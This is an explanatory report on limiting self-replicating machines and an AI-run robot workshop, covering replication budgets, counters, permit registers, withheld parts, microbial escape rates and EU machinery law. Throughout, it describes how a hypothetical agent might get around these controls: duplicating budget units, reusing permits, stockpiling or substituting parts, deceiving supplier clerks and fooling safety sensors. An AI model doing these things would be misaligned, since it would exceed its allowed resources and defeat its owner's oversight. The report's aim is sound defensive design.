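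Even specialists can miscalculate the total. For machines that spread through the galaxy, Ellery gives a population of 424 billion after 24 rounds, but the formula gives 3²⁴, or 282 billion. The larger figure is the sum of the populations after every round from 0 to 24, so it counts older machines repeatedly.

The total depends heavily on whether a machine may copy itself again in later rounds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares the formula above with a rule that limits each machine to one brood. If each brood has two machines, there are nine machines after two rounds when parents keep copying and seven when they stop after one brood. After 13 rounds, the one-brood rule gives 16,383 machines, about a hundredth of the total when parents keep copying.

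Freitas and Merkle also warn that a limit on generations is not a complete safeguard without a limit on offspring per generation. If each machine can make 1,000 copies per generation, three generations can produce about a billion machines. Limiting only the offspring doesn't work either, because even two copies per machine per generation will eventually exceed any total if the generations never end.

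Another way to end the copying is a clock, described by Freitas and Merkle, that permanently disables a machine's ability to copy itself after a fixed time. If the number of arms in the workshop doubles every week, a ten-week limit allows 1,024 of them, but if the agent finds a way to build an arm in half a week, the same limit allows over a million. Each new arm also has to keep its parent's deadline, because the copying would never end if each one started a new ten-week period.

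Running out of room or materials would also slow the copying eventually. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation that six-sided machines packed together on a flat surface can double in number about five times, after which only those at the edge have room to build. The workshop floor would fill up too, but an agent that takes orders and pays suppliers might rent a larger building.

### A budget that copying uses up

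The owner can avoid these surprises with a replication budget, which caps the copies that a machine and all its descendants may make. Each copy uses one unit of the parent's budget, and the parent and child divide the remaining units. A machine with no units can't copy itself.

To see why the total can't exceed the budget, let *M* be the number of machines and *U* the number of unspent units they all hold. Each copy raises *M* by one and lowers *U* by one, so *M* + *U* stays the same. If one machine starts with *B* units, then

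*M* + *U* = 1 + *B*

at every later moment. Since *U* can't be negative, *M* can't exceed 1 + *B*. There are at most *B* copies, whichever machines make them, in whatever order, and however they divide the units. Scrapping a machine only lowers the total.

Suppose the workshop's owner wants no more than seven arms and gives the first, arm A, six units.

| Event | Arms | Unspent units | Arms plus units |
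|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | A has 6 | 7 |
| A builds B | 2 | A has 2, B has 3 | 7 |
| B builds C | 3 | A has 2, B has 1, C has 1 | 7 |
| A builds D | 4 | A has 1, B has 1, C has 1, D has 0 | 7 |

Copying stops after three more copies. If the six on the order form limited the number of generations instead of the total number of copies, it would allow far more arms.

| Number the owner sets | Budget of that many units | That many rounds, one copy each | That many rounds, two copies each |
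|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 arms | 8 arms | 27 arms |
| 6 | 7 arms | 64 arms | 729 arms |
| 13 | 14 arms | 8,192 arms | 1,594,323 arms |

An owner who wants 1.59 million machines can have them almost as quickly under a budget as under a generation limit. But the owner has to write down a number close to 1.59 million, which a reviewer is more likely to question than a generation limit.

Budgets are less convenient in other ways. If D is the arm best placed to build the next one, it still can't do so, because it has no units. If B falls off its mount and breaks, its unspent unit is lost. The owner could let arms transfer units or claim them back from a broken arm, but each rule gives the agent another way to get units it shouldn't have. For seven arms, it is simpler for the owner to issue a replacement unit by hand.

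The proof also assumes that nobody can duplicate a unit. This assumption is unreliable if units are numbers in a computer's memory, because the machine's job is to copy itself, including its memory. An arm that copies all its memory into its child before reducing its own balance doubles the budget. The parent therefore has to record its lower balance before giving the child its share. If the power fails between the two steps, some units are lost, and the owner may end up with an arm or two fewer than planned, but never an extra one.

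### Ellery's removable memory cells

Ellery's machine keeps its building instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that stores each bit in a small magnetic ring and withstands radiation well. The design borrows from telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. These get shorter each time a human cell divides, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. The machine has a tail of blank memory cells instead, one for each round of copying it may take part in. Each round has four steps:

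1. The machine physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring it will make in this round, normally two.
3. The machine assembles the blank hardware for each offspring, including a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies its instructions into the new memory.

A program can change a number in memory by mistake, but it can't put back a piece of hardware, so Ellery considers physical removal more robust. Removing the cell before copying also helps, because if something interrupts the copying, the machine has lost a cell without gaining a copy.

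Freitas and Merkle describe a blunter device, a counter that cuts the machine's power line after a fixed number of copies. They add that the counter is unnecessary in a machine that gets all its power and instructions from outside, because its controllers can stop the supply.

With one offspring per round, the tail alone controls the copying, and Ellery expects the system to be reliable. With two, both offspring must get tails of the same length, so the machine needs the second counter to end each round and start the next. If this counter sticks, the machine can keep making offspring without removing another cell. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells often switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which lets them divide without limit.

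The second counter may not be worth the risk. Ellery prefers two offspring per round because they reach 1.5 million machines in 13 rounds instead of 20 or 21, but a round with two offspring can take longer. If a machine builds them one after the other, 13 rounds take 26 building periods, while 21 rounds of one offspring take only 21 and produce 2.1 million machines. Growth is faster with single offspring because each new machine starts building immediately instead of waiting for its sibling. Two per round is faster only if a machine can build both at the same time, which the workshop's arm can't.

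As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine and release it when the machine starts making a third offspring. The virus would overwrite the machine's neural networks so that they could do little except output their own settings. Setting every connection to zero might not be enough, because thin metal whiskers can grow between components and reconnect them. If the release depends on the machine's offspring counter and that counter sticks at one, the virus may not be released when a third offspring begins. A separate sensor that detects finished machines leaving the assembly area would be a better trigger.

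In this design, the parent also makes the child's tail. That is unavoidable on the Moon, where the machine has to make everything itself, and it does no harm if the machine follows its program. But an agent could build a longer tail to get more copies. In the workshop, the owner could instead buy sealed counters and fit one to each new arm.

### What a faulty counter can lead to

If an interlock fails, one machine loses its protection. If a copying counter fails, the machine may pass the fault on to all its descendants, and they will outnumber the lines that stop when they should. The chance that this happens somewhere grows with the number of copies. If *q* is the chance of such a failure in each copy, the formula used earlier for trial batches gives the chance of at least one failure in *N* copies:

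1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Ellery gives no failure rates, so the ones below are only examples.

| Copies made | Chance of an unlimited line if one copy in 100 million goes wrong | If one in a million goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (budget for seven arms) | 0.000006% | 0.0006% |
| 16,382 (13 rounds, one brood of two each) | 0.016% | 1.6% |
| 1,594,322 (13 rounds, two copies in each) | 1.6% | 80% |

If the counter fails once in a million copies, an unlimited line is likely by 1.59 million copies, even though that failure rate would be excellent for most equipment. To keep the chance below 1%, the counter could fail no more than once in about 160 million copies, which no manufacturer could show by testing a few thousand machines. It is much easier to reduce the risk by making fewer copies, which is a good reason to prefer small budgets whatever kind of counter the machine has.

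A machine could carry two counters, either of which can stop it. If each fails once in a million copies, independently of the other, both are very unlikely to fail in the same copy. But if 5% of failures are shared, the figure used earlier for interlocks, the chance of an unlimited line in 1.59 million copies is about 8%. A machine with a failed counter also passes the fault to its copies, which then rely on the other counter alone. Each new machine should therefore have to pass a test of both counters before it can build anything.

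Designers can also make most faults stop the copying. The copying circuit can be built to run only when current flows through an intact cell, which then burns out like a fuse. A broken wire or a missing tail then leaves the machine unable to copy itself. Faults are still dangerous if they keep the cell from burning out or let the current bypass it. Errors in the copied instructions could also allow unlimited copying, and Ellery's earlier work proposed error-correcting codes to catch them.

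As with interlocks, these probabilities don't apply when an agent is trying to defeat the protection, and the agent needs to succeed with only one machine.

### A central register of permits

The owner can instead keep the count in a central register. Before making each copy, the agent requests a permit from the register. The register checks that the total is below the cap, records the next serial number as used, then issues a signed permit for that number. The new arm won't start without the permit. UBTECH gives every robot a serial number, but Gasgoo describes the numbers as a way to trace parts and test results, so they count the factory's robots without limiting production.

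A random error in a register is usually much less serious than one in a counter that machines carry. If the register wrongly issues one extra permit per million, a run of 1.59 million copies produces one or two extra arms. Those arms still need permits to build others, so the error doesn't spread. The owner can also lower the register's cap at any time, whereas it would be hard to take back units already handed out to a thousand arms.

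But a single failure of the register can affect every machine at once. A thief who steals its signing key can issue any number of permits, and an owner who types an extra zero raises the cap tenfold. When the register goes offline, all copying stops, which is safe but disruptive. Managers may respond by keeping spare permits that somebody else can find. If the register runs on two computers that lose contact with each other, both may issue the last permit.

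An agent might also use one permit twice, so that two arms carry number 8. Neither arm can detect this by itself, but the register can if arms have to report to it regularly and number 8 appears in two places.

Neither method stops an agent from building an arm that has no counter and works without a permit. Preventing that requires something the agent can't make or buy, such as a part or program that only the owner supplies. A register covers only the manufacturers that join it. Binder argues that if one country restricted such robots, production would move to another that allowed them.

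The two methods work better together. The register could give each workshop a small budget, say six units, and issue more only after an inspection. The workshop could then keep building while the network was down, and tampering with one arm's counter would not cause the register to issue more units.

In a large factory, it is hard to decide where to put a carried counter. Forethought expects robots to come from groups of factories where many machines each make a few parts. The plant in Liuzhou already combines robot arms, transport vehicles, rotating workbenches and people, and no single machine there is the parent whose counter should go down. The register can instead count finished robots at a step they all pass through, such as the final test. It also has to count other machines that can make robots, or the agent could stay within its limit on robot arms while building milling cells that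 will make parts for many more.

The best check on either system in the workshop is for somebody to walk round once a week and compare the arms' serial numbers with the register. An arm takes a week to build another, so an unregistered arm could have made at most one copy by the time anybody found it.

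## Withholding instructions, parts or materials

A withheld input is an instruction, part, material or fuel that a machine needs and can get only from its controllers. For example, an agent could have the workshop's arm build another arm with no copy counter, but the new arm would still need motors, circuit boards and a program. If the owner is the only source of one of these, copying ends soon after the owner stops supplying it. Having the storekeeper release steel for one order is a weaker control, because the agent might buy steel elsewhere.

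Most of the theory comes from nanotechnology, where designers imagined self-copying machines smaller than a living cell. Nobody has built those machines, but biologists have put similar limits into bacteria and yeast and measured how often the limits fail.

### Instructions sent from outside

In the broadcast architecture for self-copying machines, a central computer works out each step and sends it to many machines at once. They carry it out and wait for the next. The machines store no plans, unlike living cells and the machines in many early designs, which carry a complete set of plans for copying themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1992 design in which Merkle reduced the machines to "gutless wonders" that could move an arm one nanometre to the left when told to, and do little else.

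How soon such a machine stops depends on how many instructions it can store. One of Merkle's designs let each machine store enough to keep working until the next broadcast. The rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, require each robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. If the workshop's arm stores ten seconds of movements, it stops within ten seconds of the owner cutting it off, but also stops whenever the network fails for longer than that. Storing a day's work would let it keep working through a network fault, but it could also keep building for a day after the owner cuts it off. The furnace still has to store its shutdown steps permanently so that it can reach a safe state without a signal.

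Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture inherently safe because the machines can't function on their own, but its safety depends on who controls the transmitter. The workshop's agent writes the programs, so if it also controlled the transmitter, the owner couldn't withhold them. The owner needs a separate computer, which the agent can't use, to release each program. The arm must also be unable to plan for itself, because a robot with a computer powerful enough to run an agent could write its own instructions after the broadcast ended. This is another reason to adopt the proposal by Vermeer and colleagues that simple robots shouldn't carry such a computer.

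### Parts the machine cannot make

In the vitamin architecture, a machine can make most of a copy of itself but needs some part or material from outside, much as people need vitamins from food. In Freitas and Merkle's design for a microscopic machine that builds objects from acetylene gas, each copy needs 30 atoms of silicon and 30 of tin, or a similar element, for the tips of its tools. These atoms arrive in about a dozen special molecules during the 12 days that copying takes. Products made only of carbon and hydrogen don't need these molecules, so the controllers could withhold them to stop the copying while the machines went on making useful things.

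In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose controlling self-copying machines on the Moon through two supplies that people could withhold. Sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so the machines would get salt from Earth. Without it, they couldn't make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of the magnets for their motors. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from asteroid ore through a central depot at the lunar south pole. Without these, the machines couldn't make tool steel or the cathodes for the vacuum tubes in their computers. People on Earth or at the depot could therefore each stop the copying without the other's help. Ellery and Eiben admit that central depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied, and that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars.

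### When supplies to the workshop stop

Suppose every robot arm needs a sealed motor controller that only the owner supplies, and an arm still takes a week to build another. With *A* arms and *S* spare controllers, the number of arms can never exceed *A* + *S*. If every arm keeps building, the spares last log₂(1 + *S*/*A*) weeks.

| Spare controllers | Most arms possible, starting from one | Time until the spares run out |
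|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 week |
| 7 | 8 | 3 weeks |
| 63 | 64 | 6 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 weeks |

Doubling a large stock adds only about a week of copying but doubles the number of arms, so the owner should judge a stock by how many arms it could produce rather than how long it would last. The spare controllers work like a replication budget, with the advantage that an arm can't duplicate a physical part by copying its own memory.

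After the last spare is gone, the existing arms keep working. To stop them, the owner has to withhold something they use up. If the milling cell wears out five cutters a week and has 15 in the drawer, it can run for three more weeks, or a week and a half if the agent has acquired a second mill. Nitrogen would be a bad thing to withhold, because the furnace needs it to reach a safe state.

### The Foresight Guidelines

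In 1999 and 2000, a group of nanotechnology researchers and advocates turned these ideas into voluntary rules. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), the work began in February 1999 at a workshop in Monterey, California, that the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored. The participants included Merkle, Jacobstein and Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had discussed safeguards for self-copying machines. Freitas reviewed a later draft.

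The guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, rule out machines that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggest making machines depend on broadcast instructions, or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature. They also call for designers to program in termination dates, after which a machine stops working, and to make copying leave an audit trail so investigators can trace the copies.

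If a machine does carry its own plans, the guidelines call for encrypting them so that any copying error scrambles the whole decoded blueprint and the copy never gets built. Without encryption, one wrong digit might produce a slightly different arm that still works, and later copies would inherit the change. Such encryption prevents machines from evolving by accident, but it doesn't stop an agent that has the key or can write a new plan.

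The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had warned in 1972 that self-reproducing machines could lead to ecological disaster, thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious". He added that people could relax them as they gained experience, as they had with the rules for recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Starting with strict rules makes sense on that view too. But biologists had years of experiments to learn from when they relaxed their rules, and nobody has comparable experience with self-reproducing machines.

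The guidelines had little commercial support at first. The first company to endorse them, Zyvex, employed both Freitas and Merkle. Jacobstein writes that the explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made acceptance difficult.

### Escape rates in engineered microbes

Biologists mainly use two methods to keep engineered microbes from spreading. A kill switch makes a cell destroy itself, often with a poison, when a chemical signal appears or disappears. To create nutrient dependence, biologists remove a cell's ability to make something it needs, so it dies or stops growing without a supply. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* dates the first *E. coli* strain made nutrient-dependent for safety to 1977.

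Researchers usually measure escape by spreading a known number of cells on a plate that lacks the signal or nutrient and counting the colonies that grow. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set a benchmark of one escape per 100 million cells, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. A strain that just met this benchmark would still have about 10,000 escapees in a litre of dense bacterial culture, which holds about a trillion cells.

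Dependence on a natural nutrient can fail as a control because other organisms make the nutrient too. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, removed *E. coli*'s ability to make a component of its cell wall, and about nine cells in a billion escaped within a week. Removing its ability to make thymine, a component of DNA, barely changed the rate. Both strains grew well in a broth containing the remains of dead bacteria, which supplied the nutrients they could not make.

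Mandell and colleagues then made *E. coli* depend on bipA, a synthetic amino acid (amino acids are the building blocks of proteins). They redesigned enzymes the cell needs to survive so that each would fold properly only with bipA in its core. They also looked for ways cells could escape this dependence, and dropped one redesigned enzyme because cells could survive without it by feeding on pyruvate or succinate, which occur in nature.

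Some cells of the early versions still escaped, surviving without bipA. In some, a mutation in a redesigned enzyme apparently stabilised it without bipA. In others, a mutation disabled the machinery that breaks down misfolded proteins, so the faulty enzymes lasted long enough to keep the cell alive. A strain with two redesigned enzymes showed no escapes for three days, but colonies appeared between days four and seven. The researchers then made the mechanism that inserts bipA less likely to insert natural amino acids instead. The resulting strains produced no escapes in 14 days, in a test that could have detected one in about 450 billion cells.

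Harvard Medical School's *Biological safety lock for genetically modified organisms* reports that Farren Isaacs's team at Yale achieved a similar dependence by different methods. The team found no escapes after growing about 100 billion cells in liquid for 20 days.

Making an organism depend on a synthetic nutrient doesn't guarantee containment. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a strain that carried a poison and needed a synthetic amino acid to make the antidote. One cell escaped this dependence for every 71,000 cell divisions.

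*Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies* (Lamb, Rosenbach and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a yeast kill switch that produces a poison unless camphor is present. With one copy of the switch, most cultures had escaped completely by the time of the test. With two copies, about 8 cells in a million escaped in a laboratory strain and 36 in a million in a strain from the Brazilian ethanol industry. These rates are 800 and 3,600 times the NIH benchmark. Adding more copies of the poison gene didn't help. Of seven sequenced escapees, four had mutations in the switch, and three had an intact switch and mutations elsewhere.

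Test length also affects these figures. Two samples of the same yeast began to escape at about 32 and 68 hours, but earlier tests of the poison had lasted less than 24 hours. Bisson (2025) notes in *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* that the NIH benchmark may therefore be arbitrary, and that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or prove.

Combining safeguards can work very well. *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design* cites a bacterium with several kinds of safeguard and an escape rate below 1.3 in a trillion. But *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* warns against predicting how well safeguards would work together by multiplying escape rates from different organisms and tests, so the combination itself has to be measured.

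Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer. *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* reports that containment held in a laboratory imitation of a freshwater environment, but that real environments are under-studied.

### From cells to machines

The yeast needs camphor only to keep the poison switched off, so a mutation that breaks the switch lets the cell live without camphor. BipA is harder to do without because it is a working part of an essential enzyme. Machines have a similar weakness if the withheld input only grants permission. An agent can design its next robot arm without a permit chip, but the arm won't be accurate without precision gearboxes. The owner should therefore withhold something that the machine needs to function and that is hard to make.

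An agent could also take motor controllers from broken arms, much as the bacteria fed on dead cells. This doesn't raise the number of working arms above the number of controllers the owner has supplied. But if the agent reports a controller broken, receives a replacement and then repairs the old one, there is one more working arm than the owner intended. The owner should get each broken controller back before issuing another.

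The escape rate in bacteria, fewer than one in 450 billion, can't be used to estimate how long an agent would take to find a substitute for a withheld part. Bacteria mutate at random, so a trillion cells contain an enormous number of variations, and the few that can survive without the nutrient take over. A workshop with seven arms and error-checked plans has almost no chance of escaping that way, but an agent can search for a substitute deliberately by reading catalogues, ordering samples and testing them. If each of 200 substitute parts has an independent 1% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one does, and an agent that understands electronics would try the most likely ones first.

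### Substitutes and stockpiles

Some inputs would be easy for a machine to find. Jacobstein points out that governments can partly control nuclear weapons by restricting the material needed to make them, whereas advanced nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. The silicon and tin in Freitas and Merkle's design are also common. Withholding the special molecules that contain these elements works only while the machine can't use the elements in any other form.

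Withholding an input can also stop being effective when technology improves. The workshop's milling cell can't make a motor controller, but it might make parts for a machine that can. Every year or so, the owner should have somebody try to build a working arm without the withheld part, and choose a different part to withhold if they succeed.

A material is easiest to stockpile when each copy needs very little of it. At 30 atoms of each element per copy, a milligram of silicon and tin in the right molecules would be enough for more than 100 quadrillion of Freitas and Merkle's machines. A bulky, expensive part is much harder to hoard unnoticed. An agent that expects the owner to cut off supplies could still slowly build a reserve by ordering eight controllers whenever it needs seven. The owner can prevent this by issuing each controller only when an arm is ready for it, though a late delivery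 then holds up production.

An agent has a harder time stockpiling instructions if each one works only once and expires within seconds. But an agent that records enough of them may learn to write its own, so the robot arm has to reject any that don't come from the owner.

### Who controls the supply

Whoever supplies a withheld input can stop every machine that needs it. If one company made the motor controllers for 10,000 workshops, it could raise its prices or cut off a customer in a dispute. If it went bankrupt, all the workshops would eventually have to stop building arms. The company would also attract thieves, and an agent that wanted more arms might find it easier to deceive one of the company's clerks than to design a new controller.

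A second supplier would protect the workshops if the first went bankrupt, but it would also give a thief or an agent another supplier to steal from or deceive. Requiring two of three independent people to approve each large release would not affect prices, but it is probably better against theft and deception, since no single person could then release the parts or block them.

The Foresight Guidelines recommend restricting the means of molecular manufacturing to responsible groups that follow the rules, and putting those that refuse at a competitive disadvantage. Jacobstein concedes that people would struggle to agree on who counts as responsible. Overly strict rules might also drive development underground, and a 99.99% effective ban would still leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it.

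### Whether copying is the right thing to limit

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that the ability to self-replicate is essentially worthless as a measure of danger. It compares two imaginary factories. One makes tiny building blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The other only assembles purchased blocks, which is perhaps a tenth of the work, so it is simple enough to build a copy of itself from the same blocks. The first factory is too complex to copy itself, yet a hostile government would learn more from capturing it and could also use it to make the simpler factory.

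The example shows that a machine can be dangerous without being able to copy itself. Copying can still be dangerous, because machines that double in number every week can multiply faster than inspectors can check them, whatever they make. The example also supports withholding parts, since the self-copying factory is less worrying than the other because it can't make its own blocks.

The workshop's milling cell can't copy itself, but it can make rifle parts. Withholding motor controllers limits the number of robot arms but doesn't stop the cell from making rifle parts, so the cell needs its own limit, such as a program that only the owner can release.

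## Legal rules for machines and for changes made to them

Several of the controls described so far become legal requirements for new machines in the EU on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to most assemblies with a drive system and a moving part. In the imaginary workshop, it covers the arm, the milling cell and probably the furnace, if it has a fan or a powered door. Before selling or using a new machine, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, meet a list of health and safety requirements, and attach the CE mark to show that the machine complies.

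Someone who builds a machine for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the workshop's arm assembles a second arm, the owner has to assess and mark the second arm before it starts work, even if the agent had it built without telling anyone. The agent can't take on these duties, because a manufacturer must be a natural or legal person.

The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A purpose-built instrument like the trapped-ion experiment would probably be exempt if it were in the EU. This gap is significant because laboratories have gone further than factories in letting agents control equipment.

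### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The first three rows below apply only to those machines, and the last two apply to all machines.

| Subject | What the design must ensure | Example in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Task and space | The machine doesn't act beyond its defined task and movement space | The arm moves parts but can't reach the ammonia valve |
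| Logging | Safety software can record data on its decisions, and the data remain available for a year | A record shows why the software slowed the arm |
| Correction | People can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | The supervisor can override what the arm has learned |
| Safety limits | Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings in ways that could create a hazard | The agent can't raise the furnace's safety limit |
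| Corruption | Safety-critical software and data resist accidental and deliberate changes, and the machine collects evidence of any intervention | A log shows that someone loaded new firmware |

Machines must also keep a log of new versions of their safety software for five years after each upload. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover both the hazards present on the day of sale and those the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

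How strict the rule on tasks is depends on how the task is defined. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the user, not the manufacturer, often decides what a robot does and where, and that both change frequently. If the milling cell's defined task is "cutting metal blocks", making a rifle part falls within it. A narrower definition, such as "cutting approved designs", would exclude it, but the Regulation doesn't require one.

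The logs are also limited to decisions about safety, and their only purpose under the Regulation is to show a national authority that the machine complies. For example, a log could record why the arm stopped for a person but not why the agent sought a second arm.

The Regulation covers hackers more clearly than an agent with aims of its own. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", and it isn't clear that the agent running the machine is one. Manufacturers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, but the Regulation defines this as misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The rules on safety limits and corruption have no such restriction, so the manufacturer must still keep the agent from altering the safety controller. It is less clear that the manufacturer must consider an agent that fools the controller by having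 the arm put cold steel against the controller's sensors.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess safety components that learn and learning safety systems built into machines. These are two of the six categories that the European Parliament counts as always needing outside assessment. The other four are older hazards, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools.

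The workshop's agent wouldn't need this assessment if it only ran the furnace and a separate controller with a fixed program kept the furnace safe.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers models that stop learning before anyone uses them. An example is a camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects somebody inside the fence, using a neural network that the supplier trained once and then froze.

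Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a network frozen after training is still self-evolving, because its behaviour came from training and can be unpredictable even after training ends. It says the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen, so this reading would bring most learned safety systems under the stricter rules and more business to the companies that certify them.

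The narrower reading relies on the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the EU law. One recital exempts software from the rules on outside assessment if it can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out particular automated tasks. A frozen network can't learn, but it isn't obvious that anyone "programmed" its responses. Another recital justifies the stricter treatment by citing these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, all of which a frozen network can have. The wider reading therefore fits the reasons for the rule better, although the narrower one is closer to the word "self-evolving".

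The camera's supplier probably needs a notified body under either reading, at least until harmonised standards fully cover the new AI requirements. (Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised, and a machine that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.) Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers can avoid outside assessment only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), stakeholders were concerned that existing standards cover the new AI requirements only partly. The dispute matters more for safety software on neither list, such as a program that predicts gas leaks.

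The question is harder for an agent, because its behaviour can change even when its underlying model is frozen. It may keep notes on past jobs and rewrite the code it uses for the next one. The phrase "behaviour or logic" seems wide enough to cover this, so the limits on task and space should apply to a machine whose control system includes such an agent.

The Commission is preparing a guide that should help. Its machinery expert group approved chapters on four subjects, including corruption, on 5 November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editors of the Commission's guide hadn't fully agreed on a separate draft about AI in safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be binding, so a court may have to settle the matter.

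### When a change makes the owner a manufacturer

The CE mark describes a machine as its manufacturer designed it, but an agent can change how the machine works after delivery. The Regulation calls a change a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
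3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They must reassess it, declare on their own responsibility that it complies, and involve a notified body where the rules require one. Hobbyists who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. Since the agent isn't a legal person, the workshop's owner would presumably be responsible for its changes.

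| Change by the agent | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new program for milling a bracket | No | The manufacturer expects new programs |
| A furnace recipe with an unplanned gas, which needs a new leak detector wired to the safety controller | Yes | It adds a hazard and requires a new protective device |
| Code that makes the arm faster than planned, so the gate needs a lock wired to the safety relay | Yes | It increases the risk and requires a new protective device |
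| The same code, where the existing fence and gate are still adequate | No | It requires no new protection |
| A longer, unplanned gripper that needs a stronger base | Yes | The arm could otherwise tip over |

The fourth condition excludes many harmful changes. A recipe that ruins 200 shafts doesn't count, because it endangers nobody. A change that makes an accident more likely doesn't count either if it requires no new guard or structural measure. However, an owner can't avoid the rule by failing to install a guard that the change requires.

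The definition suits a factory that rebuilds a machine every few years better than one whose agent edits control code every day. If the agent makes ten edits a week and one in fifty is substantial, the owner has to find about ten substantial edits a year among more than 500, preferably before the machine runs them, and reassess the machine for each one.

A manufacturer can reduce this work by planning for the agent's changes. It could state that the agent may rewrite the arm's movements within a marked area at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, assess the risks of that whole range, and have the safety controller block anything outside it. Edits within the range are then foreseen, and the owner has to examine only requests to go beyond it. A manufacturer that wrote "the agent may change anything" would have to assess the risks of everything the agent might foreseeably do, which would be very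 hard to do honestly.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until this summer, any AI safety component that needed outside assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation was also due to be classified as high-risk under the AI Act, which would have added duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Mahler found that the two laws overlapped on oversight and record-keeping but differed in the details. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires a year of data on safety decisions, while the AI Act requires at least six months of event logs.

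The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely ended this overlap on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

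The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For about 18 months, therefore, the Machinery Regulation's rules will apply to machinery but the additional AI duties may not. An unofficial commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe, is more cautious and says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

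The AI Act's narrower definition of "safety component" may affect agents more. It now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, performance or quality control, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. The workshop's agent could therefore count as a safety component if one of its mistakes could release ammonia, but probably wouldn't if a separate controller reliably prevented the leak.

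### Standards for robots and for AI in safety functions

The law sets what a machine must achieve and leaves most of the engineering to standards. For industrial robots, the main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the fence, the gripper and the task. The revision makes the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. It also treats collaboration as a property of the application, not the robot, because whether an arm is safe beside people depends on what it holds, such as a sponge or a knife.

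ISO 10218 doesn't explain how to show that a neural network is reliable enough to stop a robot. The safety integrity levels described earlier depend on estimates of how often parts fail, but a network can misidentify a person even when every part works. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts uses of AI by their connection to safety. These range from AI that carries out the safety function itself to AI that engineers have separated so well that it can't affect the safety function, as the workshop's owner tries to do with the agent.

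The two organisations then began turning the report into a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, which was still in draft in 2025. Publication alone wouldn't give manufacturers a presumption of compliance with EU law, because that presumption requires a standard the Commission has recognised. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet, although the legal requirements apply in full. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science, to limit their liability.

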